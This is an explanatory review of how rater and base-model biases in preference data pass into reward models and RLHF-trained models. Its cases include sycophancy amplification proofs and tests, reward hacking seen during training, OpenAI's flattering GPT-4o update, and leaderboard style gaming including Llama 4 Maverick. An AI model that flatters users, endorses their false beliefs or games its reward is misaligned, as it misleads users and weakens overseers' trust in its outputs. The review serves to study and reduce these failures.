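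Among ten leading reward models, those built on Meta's Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Google's Gemma, which ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for a question about the worst thing ever. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. On average, the ten highest-scoring answers included five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama-based models.

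Those ten models also differed in their training data, so Christian and colleagues trained their own pairs of reward models, one on Llama 3.2 3B and one on Gemma 2 2B, with the same comparisons and settings. The gap appeared again. On Skywork's 77,000 comparisons, it narrowed early in training, then leveled off about a third of the way through without closing. In samples of 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another dataset, the gap shrank as the sample grew, but it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to largely offset it.

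Reward models built on Qwen still differed from both of the others even after training on 100,000 comparisons. There was also a striking gap between two published reward models that had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. Their training method deliberately preserves some of the base model's abilities, and it may have preserved the base model's values too.

The gap seems to come from the base models. Before any preference training, Llama gave relatively more probability to agency words and Gemma to communion words.

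Auditing a reward model gives limited evidence about its raters' values, because the base model also affects the scores. Someone who examined only the Gemma-based model might conclude that the raters cared more about relationships than achievement, but the same raters' choices produced a Llama-based model with a different balance. Comparisons constrain the scores mainly for the kinds of answers that raters saw, and raters rarely see "love" compared with "freedom". The base model affects how the reward model generalizes to other answers. The Borda theorem doesn't account for this effect, because it treats every answer's score as a free parameter.

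Raters may still contribute to the biases toward length and flattery. One-word answers can't test for either bias, and preferring communion over agency isn't a mistake in the way that endorsing a false belief is. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tested four reward models, including both Llama and Gemma versions, but its main results average over them. Repeating the edited-pair test on reward models built from several base models with identical training data would show how much of each bias comes from the base model.

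### Raters under strain

Working conditions may also affect raters' choices. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that people who label distressing material for long periods may start to favor answers that offer immediate, unconditional emotional validation. If a fraction f of the labels come from raters affected this way, and the effect raises their chance of choosing such an answer by δ, the chance across all labels rises by fδ. With f = 20% and δ = 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53–47 in favor of the validating answer, and a Bradley-Terry reward model learns to score that answer 0.12 higher.

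This shift is a bias, so collecting more labels would not remove it. Shared conditions would also make it harder to measure. If raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, 1,000 raters provide only as much information as 48 independent ones.

The paper proposes a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but it contains no data from raters, and all of these numbers are illustrative. Its evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labeling, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that there is little direct evidence about people who compare answers. If they are right, raters' choices should drift during a session and after a run of distressing prompts. It would count against the hypothesis if choices stayed stable after the auditor accounted for changes in topic, model and instructions.

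Properly testing whether raters' states affect models requires records of who labeled what and when, which companies rarely release. The proposed pilot study, not yet run, would instead look for emotional validation in the answers of three successive versions of Tulu 3, an open model. It can check whether the measurements work, but it can't test the effect of raters' states, especially since GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for Tulu 3's training.

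## From biased reward to biased policy: proofs and tests

When raters share a bias, an answer's win-probability reward includes the bias's average effect across the comparison answers. Developers can sometimes reduce this effect by choosing different comparison answers, but only if the bias affects some comparisons more than others. During training, any remaining bias changes how often the policy gives the favored answers.

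### How rater bias enters the reward

Suppose unbiased raters would prefer y to y′ with probability P*(y ≻ y′), but the actual raters prefer it with probability

P(y ≻ y′) = P*(y ≻ y′) + b(y, y′),

where b(y, y′) is the bias in that comparison. Averaging both sides over opponents gives

r_μ(y) = r*_μ(y) + E_{y′∼μ}[b(y, y′)],

so each answer's reward shifts by its average bias against the answers in μ. The two probabilities in a pair sum to 1, so b(y′, y) = −b(y, y′), and whatever the bias adds to one answer's chances it takes from the other's. Over all the answers in μ, the shifts therefore average zero, and the average reward stays at 0.5. A developer who watches only that average can't detect even a severe bias.

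**A fixed bonus.** Let A(y) be 1 if an answer has some feature, such as flattery, and 0 if it doesn't. If raters add δ to the probability that an answer with the feature wins against one without it, then b(y, y′) = δ(A(y) − A(y′)). The reward of y shifts by δ(A(y) − a), where a is the share of opponents with the feature. Since a is the same for every answer, answers with the feature gain exactly δ relative to those without it, whatever the opponent distribution μ. With a bonus of 6 percentage points, about the largest effect in Sharma and colleagues' audit, training at τ = 0.1 multiplies the odds of the favored answer by an extra factor of 1.8.

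A bonus can't add a fixed amount to the probability of winning when one answer already wins almost every time. Adding a constant to the log-odds may be more realistic. A bonus of 0.4 then turns a 50% chance of winning into 60%, but a 95% chance into only 97%. The bias would have less effect on the win probability in lopsided comparisons, but so would real differences in quality. If unbiased preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the biased ones also follow it, with the bonus added to the score of every answer that has the feature. No choice of μ can then change the biased ranking.

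**A bias in some comparisons.** In the running example, raters chose the correction over agreement with the user's false belief 45% of the time. Suppose unbiased raters would have chosen it 65% of the time and judged the other pairs as these raters did. The bias then reduces the correction's lead over the agreement by 0.20 times the share of opponents that aren't hedges.

| Opponents | Correction's lead, unbiased raters | Correction's lead, actual raters |
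|---|---|---|
| One third of each | 0.150 | 0.017 |
| 60% corrections, 20% agreements, 20% hedges | 0.150 | −0.010 |
| Only corrections | 0.150 | −0.050 |
| Only hedges | 0.150 | 0.150 |

With equal shares and τ = 0.1, the best policy endorses the false belief 40% of the time, compared with 16% if the raters had been unbiased.

Using only hedges as opponents removes the bias here, but only because the example assumes that raters judge hedges fairly. If they also overrated agreement in comparisons with hedges, some of the bias would remain. A developer would need to know which comparisons to trust, and the labels don't show that. Self-play raises the bias toward its full 20 points in this example, because the policy gradually stops hedging.

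### The covariance theorem

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a formula for how much training changes the frequency of any behavior. Let A(y) now be 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 otherwise. For the best policy π* under a KL penalty,

E_{π*}[A] − E_{π_ref}[A] = Cov_{π_ref}(A, exp(r/τ)) / Z,

where Z is the average of exp(r/τ) over the reference policy's answers. Sycophancy therefore rises exactly when, among those answers, agreement goes together with a high value of exp(r/τ).

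The proof takes three steps:

1. The best policy multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/τ)/Z, so E_{π*}[A] = E_{π_ref}[A exp(r/τ)]/Z.
2. The starting frequency E_{π_ref}[A] equals E_{π_ref}[A] · E_{π_ref}[exp(r/τ)]/Z, because the second average is Z itself.
3. Subtracting the two gives the average of a product minus the product of the averages, which is the covariance, divided by Z.

The theorem applies to any reward, including a win probability. It has a simpler form for a yes/no behavior such as agreement. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀, where m₁ is the average of exp(r/τ) over agreeing answers and m₀ is the average over the others.

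In the running example with equal shares and τ = 0.1, m₁ is 207 and m₀ is 155, which is the average of 245 for the correction and 65 for the hedge. The odds of agreement rise by a factor of 1.34, so the share of agreement rises from 33.3% to 40.1%. Sycophancy increases even though the correction has the highest reward, because m₁ is higher than the average for the two alternatives. A developer who checked only whether the reward model ranks the correction first would miss this increase.

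Shapira and colleagues point out that the shift is close to zero when the reference policy is already confident and almost never agrees with a false belief. The shift is small in percentage points, but the rare behavior can still become much more common. If the model initially agrees 1% of the time and m₁/m₀ is 10, it ends up agreeing about 9% of the time.

### Weak and strong optimization

When τ is large, training changes the policy only slightly, and exp(r/τ) is close to 1 + r/τ. If p is the starting share of agreeing answers, the theorem then reduces to

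change in agreement ≈ p(1 − p)Δ/τ,

where Δ, the *mean gap*, is the average reward of agreeing answers minus the average reward of the others. Weak optimization therefore increases sycophancy on a prompt whenever Δ is positive. In the running example, Δ is 0.533 − 0.483 = 0.05. With unbiased raters it would have been −0.05, so here the bias decides whether training makes the model more or less sycophantic.

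With stronger optimization, the highest rewards matter more than the averages, and the direction can reverse. In the running example, agreement peaks at 41% of answers when τ is about 0.07, then falls to 30% at τ = 0.02 because the correction's tiny advantage in reward has more influence.

The reversal can also go the other way, as it does when the two groups in one of Shapira and colleagues' examples are swapped. Suppose every correction scores 1, nine in ten agreeing answers score 0, and the tenth scores 5. Corrections have the higher average score, and if half of the model's answers agree at the start, weak optimization at τ = 5 lowers that share to 49%. Stronger optimization at τ = 1 raises it to 85%, because it favors the rare agreeing answers that score 5. A developer who runs only a small test with weak optimization could therefore miss the increase in agreement that a longer run would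 cause.

### Best-of-N selection

Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for best-of-N. If U(y) is the share of the reference policy's answers that score no higher than y, and ties are rare, then

change in agreement = N · Cov_{π_ref}(A, U^{N−1}).

Agreement becomes more common if agreeing answers are overrepresented near the top of the ranking, and a larger N puts more weight on the highest-ranked answers. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun et al., 2024) uses the same weight, N · U^{N−1}, to design rewards for models whose answers will later go through best-of-N selection.

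U depends only on the order of the rewards, so a small bias can change best-of-N's output far more than it changes the trained policy. With opponents in equal shares, the correction's reward is 0.017 higher than the agreement's, and best-of-4 from an even mix of the three answers returns the agreement 18.5% of the time. When 60% of the opponents are corrections, the agreement's reward is 0.010 higher, and best-of-4 returns it 80.2% of the time. At τ = 0.1, the same change raises the trained policy's probability of giving the agreement only from 40.1% to 47.9%.

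*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) is more favorable to best-of-N. It proves that best-of-N with a well-chosen N achieves the best possible win rate if the reward model orders most pairs of the reference policy's answers correctly. But a reward model with a low average error can still make mistakes at the top of its ranking. If it wrongly ranks 1% of answers above the rest, best-of-16 returns one of them 15% of the time and best-of-100 63% of the time. Sriraman and Block likewise find that a large N still allows reward hacking, and they propose a version of best-of-N that penalizes answers the reference policy would rarely give.

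### Tracing the gap back to the raters

To connect the mean gap to rater bias, Shapira and colleagues look at *mixed pairs*, in which one answer agrees with the false belief and the other corrects it. Their statistic is the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer:

B = E[log(P(y₁ ≻ y₀) / P(y₀ ≻ y₁))],

where y₁ is a random agreeing answer from the reference policy and y₀ a random correcting one. If the Bradley-Terry model holds and the reward model fits it perfectly, the log-odds of each pair equal the difference in scores, so B equals the mean gap Δ.

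B can be negative even when raters usually prefer agreement. Suppose all corrections are equally good, and nine in ten agreeing answers each beat a correction 60% of the time, while the remaining tenth win only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of mixed pairs, but B = 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen even if agreement wins almost every time. An audit that counts how often agreeing answers win therefore can't determine the sign of the gap in an ordinary reward model.

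However, the negative gap does little to stop training from increasing agreement. Training quickly eliminates the terrible agreeing answers, and the remaining agreeing answers score higher than the corrections. In this example, agreement becomes less common only if τ is above about 10. At τ = 1, it rises from 50% to 57%.

A win-probability reward behaves differently. Let W be the average probability that an agreeing answer beats a non-agreeing one, with both drawn from the reference policy, and suppose that the comparison answers come from the same policy. If a share a of them agree with the user, the average rewards are

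- **agreeing answers:** 0.5a + W(1 − a)
- **other answers:** (1 − W)a + 0.5(1 − a)

The difference is W − 0.5 for any value of a, whether or not the Bradley-Terry model holds. So for this reward, counting wins in mixed pairs does give the sign of the gap. In the example with the terrible answers, the gap is 0.04 in favor of agreement, while the log-odds reward has a gap of −0.09. Bounding the reward reduces the effect of extreme losses as well as extreme wins, and in this example the extreme losses counted against sycophancy.

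If the Bradley-Terry model doesn't hold, B can give the wrong sign for the fitted reward model. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers where B is 0.32 but the best-fitting scores have a mean gap of −0.07. One agreeing answer beats one of the corrections 98% of the time, and that pair dominates the average log-odds. The agreeing answers win only 48% of mixed pairs, so W − 0.5 gives the right sign. The Borda theorem suggests that this is because fitted scores follow average win rates rather than average log-odds.

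Shapira and colleagues also prove a lower bound on Δ for such cases. If all the true and fitted probabilities for mixed pairs lie between d and 1 − d, and the fitted ones are off by ε on average, then Δ is at least B − ε/(d(1 − d)). This guarantees a positive Δ only when B is larger than the correction term ε/(d(1 − d)), which is a demanding condition. In the running example, counting hedges as non-agreeing answers, B is 0.20 but the correction term is about 0.28, so the bound can't show that Δ is positive. The fitted scores do favor agreement, by about 0.20.

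Shapira and colleagues suggest that the bias may arise because raters find agreement more supportive or hold the false belief themselves. They conjecture that the second cause is strongest when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers, but they don't recommend a particular test. Randomly assigning either the prompt's author or another rater to judge the answers to each prompt would test this conjecture.

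### Tests of the reward gap

Shapira and colleagues measured the gap on factual questions to which they had added a user's mistaken view. In some prompts, the user ended with a tentative guess ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure"), and in others the user challenged the model's previous answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to be accurate and correct any mistake. Three public reward models trained on human comparisons, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored all 128 answers.

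Answers that agreed with a user's mistake had a higher average score than answers that corrected it on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The share was similar across the three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged a previous answer. These shares alone don't determine whether training would increase overall sycophancy, which also depends on the size of each score gap and how often the model agreed before training.

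The instructions may have changed more about the answers than their agreement with the user. Shapira and colleagues note that the supportive answers could also be more encouraging or assertive, and they didn't control for length or tone. The theorem concerns the reference policy's own answers, but the balanced sets differ from what a model would write without such instructions. Also, not every prompt contained a clear mistake. One example asks for the model's favorite color and suggests blue.

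The next experiment tested whether the gap predicts the effect of optimization. It divided the prompts by the sign of the gap, sampled new answers from a different model, and used best-of-N to select among them. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the gap favored agreement and fell on prompts where it favored correction.

This result shows that a gap measured on artificial answers carries over to another model's ordinary answers, which the theorem alone doesn't guarantee. But the gap and the selection of answers were both based on the same reward model's scores, so a link between them is unsurprising. The experiment also starts from finished reward models and doesn't measure B in their training data, so the evidence that rater bias leads to a reward gap comes from the proofs and the separate audits of preference data.

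The researchers also found that an existing model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than the model its training started from. This is consistent with their account, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward gap.

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, earlier found a similar effect in a different task. They asked a model for feedback on 300 poems and varied whether the user claimed to like or dislike each one. Using UltraRM, an open reward model, to select among up to 32 answers made the feedback depend more on the user's stated opinion.

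### The smallest penalty that prevents an increase

Subtracting a penalty from the reward of agreeing answers can counteract the bias. For a fixed bonus δ, a penalty of exactly δ removes the bias whatever the comparison distribution is, but the developer has to know δ. Shapira and colleagues avoid this by setting a more modest goal, which is that training shouldn't make the model agree with false beliefs more often than the reference policy does. Among all policies that meet this condition, they find the one closest in KL divergence to the ordinary optimum. It results from replacing the reward with

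r(y) − λA(y), where λ = max{0, τ log(m₁/m₀)}.

The penalty multiplies m₁ by exp(−λ/τ). If m₁ is larger than m₀, this choice of λ makes the two equal, so the odds of agreement don't change. If m₁ is already smaller, no penalty is needed.

In the running example at τ = 0.1, a penalty with λ of only 0.029 lowers agreement from 40.1% back to 33.3%, and raises the correction from 47.4% to 52.8% and the hedge from 12.5% to 13.9%. The change is minimal in the sense that it preserves the ratio of corrections to hedges. The penalty prevents training from increasing sycophancy, but the model still endorses the false belief a third of the time, twice as often as it would have with unbiased raters.

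Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts that contain false beliefs, because calculating a separate λ for each prompt would take a lot of computation. The single penalty keeps average sycophancy from rising, though sycophancy can still rise on some prompts and fall on others.

Both versions need a reliable detector of agreement. Agreement can be implicit, as when an answer accepts the user's premise and presents evidence selectively, and a policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. The penalty also applies only when the user is wrong, so the developer needs a way to identify false beliefs. Penalizing all agreement would remove that need but would also penalize the model for confirming true beliefs. On subjects where a developer can reliably identify false beliefs, rewarding accuracy directly might be simpler.

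Shapira and colleagues didn't train a model with their penalty. In the closest test of its general form, Papadatos and Freedman trained a linear classifier to recognize sycophancy from the reward model's internal activations, then subtracted its output from the reward. With this change, stronger best-of-N selection made feedback on poems less dependent on the user's opinion instead of more. But they only selected among a fixed model's answers, so they didn't test whether a policy trained on this reward would learn to evade the classifier. They also left for future work how much the change worsens other qualities of the answers.

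In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) used an agreement penalty in training. Their five-component GRPO reward also covered resistance to pressure, use of the evidence in the prompt and factual correctness. On a separate test, wrong answers suggested by a user swayed the trained models 16 to 17 percentage points less often. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate fell from 71.5% to 55.0%.

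That improvement came from the whole package, which contained no reward model trained on human preferences. When the researchers removed only the agreement penalty, their measure of generic agreement rose from 0 to 0.29 and their other measures barely changed. But that measure used the same formula as the penalty, and the model had scored between 0 and 0.07 on it before training. The penalty therefore seems mainly to have prevented generic agreement that the other components would have caused. It also applied when the evidence supported the user, so the other components had to offset its pressure against justified agreement.

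### Penalties that change during training

Designing a penalty in advance requires knowing which behavior to penalize. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, instead look for new problems while training is under way. Their method, Dynalize, published in October 2026, uses the reward

r_t(x, y) = r_RM(x, y) − 0.5 × (number of active penalties that apply to y),

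where r_RM is an ordinary reward model's score. Every five training steps, a language model reads 32 recent answers with their scores. It looks for flaws in answers that scored above their group's average and can add one penalty to the list. A smaller model checks every new answer against the list, and the method drops a penalty once none of the sampled answers trigger it.

The researchers trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, for 200 steps on each of two tasks. They scored counseling from 1 to 6 and creative writing from 0 to 100.

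| Task and reward | Best benchmark score | Final benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Counseling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counseling, with evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Writing, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Writing, with evolving penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Without penalties, the reward model's score kept rising while the benchmark scores fell. By the end of training, about 60% of counseling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". With penalties, the final policy scored higher than the best saved version from training without them, so the penalties did more than delay a collapse.

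The same model wrote the penalties and judged the benchmarks, which could have biased the results toward the penalized policy. For counseling, Baldo and colleagues had two other models judge the same conversations, and both also preferred the penalized policy. All three models could still share a bias, and the study includes no human evaluation of the trained policies.

The 20 penalties from the counseling run covered habits such as asking several questions at once, giving unrequested explanations of techniques and offering excessive reassurance. None penalized agreeing with a false belief, so the experiment doesn't test whether evolving penalties reduce sycophancy. They might, if the model writing them detected the pattern. But a false answer that sounds helpful is harder to detect than a repeated opening word, and the method can respond only after a pattern has begun to spread.

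Baldo and colleagues also tried to fix the reward model. They added about 15,000 pairs to its roughly 30,000 training examples, each consisting of a good answer that triggered no penalties and an answer that triggered at least one. The new reward model was about as accurate as the old one (78.6% against 78.5%). When they trained a policy on it, reward hacking returned, mostly through different behaviors. This supports Lamparth and colleagues' warning that removing one bias can move the problem to another feature.

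Shapira and colleagues' penalty has a guarantee but requires a known behavior and a reliable detector. Dynalize can discover behaviors, but its penalty weight of 0.5 has no such justification, and its relative size depends on the reward model's scale. By the end of ordinary training, for example, the average reward was 1.0 in counseling and 12.2 in writing. If rewards were win probabilities, 0.5 would always be half the full range. This would make penalties easier to compare across tasks, although developers would still need to choose their size.

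### What bounding the reward can fix

A win-probability reward limits how much any one answer can gain from an extreme score, which helps explain why Preference as Reward kept training stable for longer. In the example where one in ten agreeing answers scored 5, training on the raw scores at τ = 1 raised agreement from 50% to 85%. If the reward is instead the probability of beating a correction, σ(r − 1), agreement rises only to 51% at τ = 0.25, which makes the penalty comparable for closely matched answers. But at τ = 0.1 it reaches 93%, because the agreeing answers that scored 5 still rank first.

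*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) gives a theoretical reason why extreme scores matter. It models the reward as true quality plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially, a policy can score arbitrarily high on the KL-penalized objective while its true quality is hardly better than the reference policy's. If the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, optimization improves quality. Bounding the reward rules out extreme values, but it doesn't make the error independent of quality. For example, a bias towards agreeing with false beliefs produces the largest errors on wrong answers.

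Balashankar and colleagues convert a reward model's scores into win probabilities. An answer's *calibrated reward* is the share of the reference policy's answers that the answer outscores, counting ties as half. They prove that this reward stays the same under any transformation of the scores that preserves their order, and that it never ranks one answer above another that the original reward model scored higher.

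In one experiment, they planted phrases at the start of preferred answers in the training data, such as "Sure" for helpfulness, then tested reward models on pairs where the phrase appeared in the rejected answer instead. Calibrated reward models chose the right answer more often than uncalibrated ones, but this isn't evidence that bounding removes a learned bias. By the paper's proof, calibrating a given reward model can't reverse its choice between two answers to the same prompt, so the improvement must come from ties or from some other difference between the models.

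## Evidence from deployed systems

Experiments don't settle whether biased approval matters in products that millions of people use. Deployed models involve real users and full-scale training, but their developers rarely disclose which rewards they combined or how they weighted them. Outsiders also can't compare a deployed model with a copy trained without the suspect reward. Much of what they know comes from companies describing their own mistakes.

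### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI responded on Sunday, April 27, by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

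OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account on May 2. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favor agreeable answers, so it probably amplified the shift. OpenAI did not say what the primary signal was.

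Invented numbers can illustrate how this could happen. Suppose that, on average, the primary signal rewards agreeing with a false belief 0.10 less than correcting it, while thumbs ratings reward agreeing 0.15 more. If thumbs ratings get a share w of the weight, the combined gap (the reward for agreeing minus the reward for correcting) is −0.10(1 − w) + 0.15w, which is positive when w exceeds 40%. At w = 30%, the gap is −0.025. If a different change raises the gap by 0.05, either change alone leaves it negative, but the two together make it +0.025. This would fit OpenAI's remark that each change had looked beneficial individually.

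A thumbs-up rates a single answer rather than comparing two. The case is therefore evidence that bias in users' approval can enter training, not that pairwise rewards have a flaw of their own. It also doesn't suggest that comparisons would have prevented the problem, since a user who likes agreement can also choose the more agreeable of two answers.

OpenAI's tests before launch mostly looked good. Its offline evaluations, including those of behavior, showed no general problem, but none of those used for deployment decisions tracked sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. At least one of these measures was the same kind of signal as the new reward, and a model that earns approval through flattery should do well on it.

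Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test compared the new model with an older one, but it tested the whole update at once, so it couldn't separate the effect of the thumbs reward from that of memory or fresher data. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad increase. It published no figures for any of this. OpenAI knew what was in the reward and was admitting an error, so its explanation deserves some weight, but nobody outside the company can check it.

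After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would:

- add sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process
- let problems such as hallucination, deception and personality block a launch, even when A/B tests look good
- give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before its general release
- revise its use of feedback to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight.

The last change would help if users come to regret answers that pleased them at first, but it would help less with users who keep enjoying flattery.

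### Controlling for style on a public leaderboard

Users' approval also decides the rankings on LMArena (originally Chatbot Arena, now Arena). *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the procedure. A visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two models the platform chose, and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so reputation can't influence the vote. A Bradley-Terry model then turns the votes into scores, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

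In August 2024 the research group that ran the site asked why small models such as GPT-4o mini ranked so high. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced *style control*, which adds terms for length and formatting to the fit:

P(A ≻ B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ·z).

Here β_A and β_B are the two models' scores, z contains the differences in style between their answers, and γ contains the weight of each difference. The fit estimates the scores and weights together. The four style features are an answer's length in tokens and its counts of headers, lists and bold passages. LMSYS calculates the difference in a feature f as (f_A − f_B)/(f_A + f_B), then standardizes it. Before standardization, 20 extra tokens count as 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500.

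Length had a weight of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. Between two equally good models, an answer that is one standard deviation longer therefore wins about 56% of the time. When LMSYS left length out, the weight of lists rose to 0.111, presumably because longer answers contain more lists.

The table shows how some of the ranks changed.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
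|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Formatting alone moved GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Opus further than length alone did, even though formatting had smaller weights. How far a model moves also depends on how unusual its style is.

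For answers of similar length, the length term is close to a bonus for each answer, proportional to the logarithm of its length. Subtracting that bonus corrects the ranking as long as the weight measures only bias, which may not be true here. LMSYS points out that its data are observational, and that a step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better. Style control would then remove credit the answer deserved. It also leaves in place any bias it doesn't measure, including a preference for answers that agree with the user.

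In April 2025 Arena added emoji and tone to the style features its ranking adjusts for, using a language model to classify tone. Arena reports that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. After the adjustment, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking and Claude 3.7 rose. The 64% is a raw win rate, so it may partly reflect the quality of the models that write cheerfully.

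The weights also vary with the task. In August 2025, LMArena went back to an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit as the default for its search leaderboard because style had different effects there than in chat (*Leaderboard Changelog*, 2025).

In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested the Bradley-Terry formula on 1.8 million of the site's votes and found that votes between versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as the formula predicts. They attribute this to people comparing near-copies on the few details that differ. Correcting for this barely changed the order of the leaderboard. It could matter more in training, where all the answers come from one policy and the size of a reward gap affects how much that policy changes, but they didn't test that.

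### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta launched its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised that an "experimental chat version" of Maverick had scored 1417 on LMArena. The version developers could download was a different model. The Interconnects commentary *Llama 4* called the results "fake" because Meta hadn't released the model that produced them.

Meta replied that it experiments with many variants and that this one was optimized for chat. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, the leaderboard's rules did not specifically forbid customized models, and Meta had entered this one under a name ending in "Experimental". LMArena disagreed with Meta's reading of the rules. In an April 8 statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), it wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also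 released more than 2,000 of the model's battles and added the downloadable version to the site. AiNews reports that the downloadable version ranked below older models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Meta's departing chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, posted in January 2026.

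The Decoder (2025) found that, in the released battles, the experimental model gave longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. Together with the model's fall under sentiment control, this suggests that its rank was partly due to style. The two Mavericks are the closest comparison here between a model tuned for voters and one that wasn't. But Meta didn't disclose how their training differed, so the experimental version may also have given better answers, and outsiders can't tell which reward produced its style.

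Arena's main leaderboard has applied style control by default since May 2025. The April 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* requires a company that lists a model shortly before its public release to confirm in writing that the listed and released versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

### Selecting and training models on votes

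Companies can also use the site to decide which models to release. Arena tells visitors that their votes on codenamed models can influence "which models move forward". *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 private variants that Meta tested on Arena before launching Llama 4. If a company keeps the variant with the highest score, it is applying best-of-N selection to whole models.

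Singh and colleagues argue that this inflates scores. In its rebuttal, Arena estimated the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, enough to turn an even match into a 51.6% win rate, and expected it to vanish as new votes came in. It should vanish if the winning variant was merely lucky, but if the variant won because voters like emojis, the advantage will last because new voters will like them too. Arena also argues that any larger gain must come from real improvements to the model, which is true only if the answers voters prefer are better.

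The two sides also disagree about the effect of training on Arena's data. Singh and colleagues raised the share of such data in a training mix from zero to 70%, and the model's win rate on the ArenaHard benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that an AI judge scores that benchmark, so the result is weak evidence of how people would vote. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since Arena runs the leaderboard and several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models on it.

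*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a public experiment in October 2026 in which ten AI agents each trained an assistant from the same base model. People at a research conference and online then voted between pairs of the assistants' answers without knowing which model wrote them. The longer answer won 72% of decisive votes. Each agent received the votes on its own model and had three more days to improve it. Nobody told the agents what patterns the votes contained, but one concluded that length was "the only lever" and pushed its model towards longer answers. Another used a reward model that, by the agent's own measurement, predicted votes about as well as length alone did.

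After the second round of training, eight of the ten models had moved closer to a fixed reference model, NVIDIA's own assistant, in ratings that controlled for style. The biggest gain, 172 points, went to a model whose median answer grew from 61 to 508 tokens. Some of that gain was surely deserved, because many of the model's early answers had been too short to be useful. Longer answers weren't necessary for improvement, since another model gained 98 points while its answers stayed about the same length.

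Gains in ratings were not clearly related to gains on benchmarks (a correlation of −0.19). One model's rating from voters rose by 68 points while its score on a test of harmful compliance, where higher is worse, rose from 2.6 to 24.5. Huang and colleagues caution that the agents also had extra time and computing power in the second round. No agent had the same resources without the votes, so the experiment can't show how much of any change came from human feedback.
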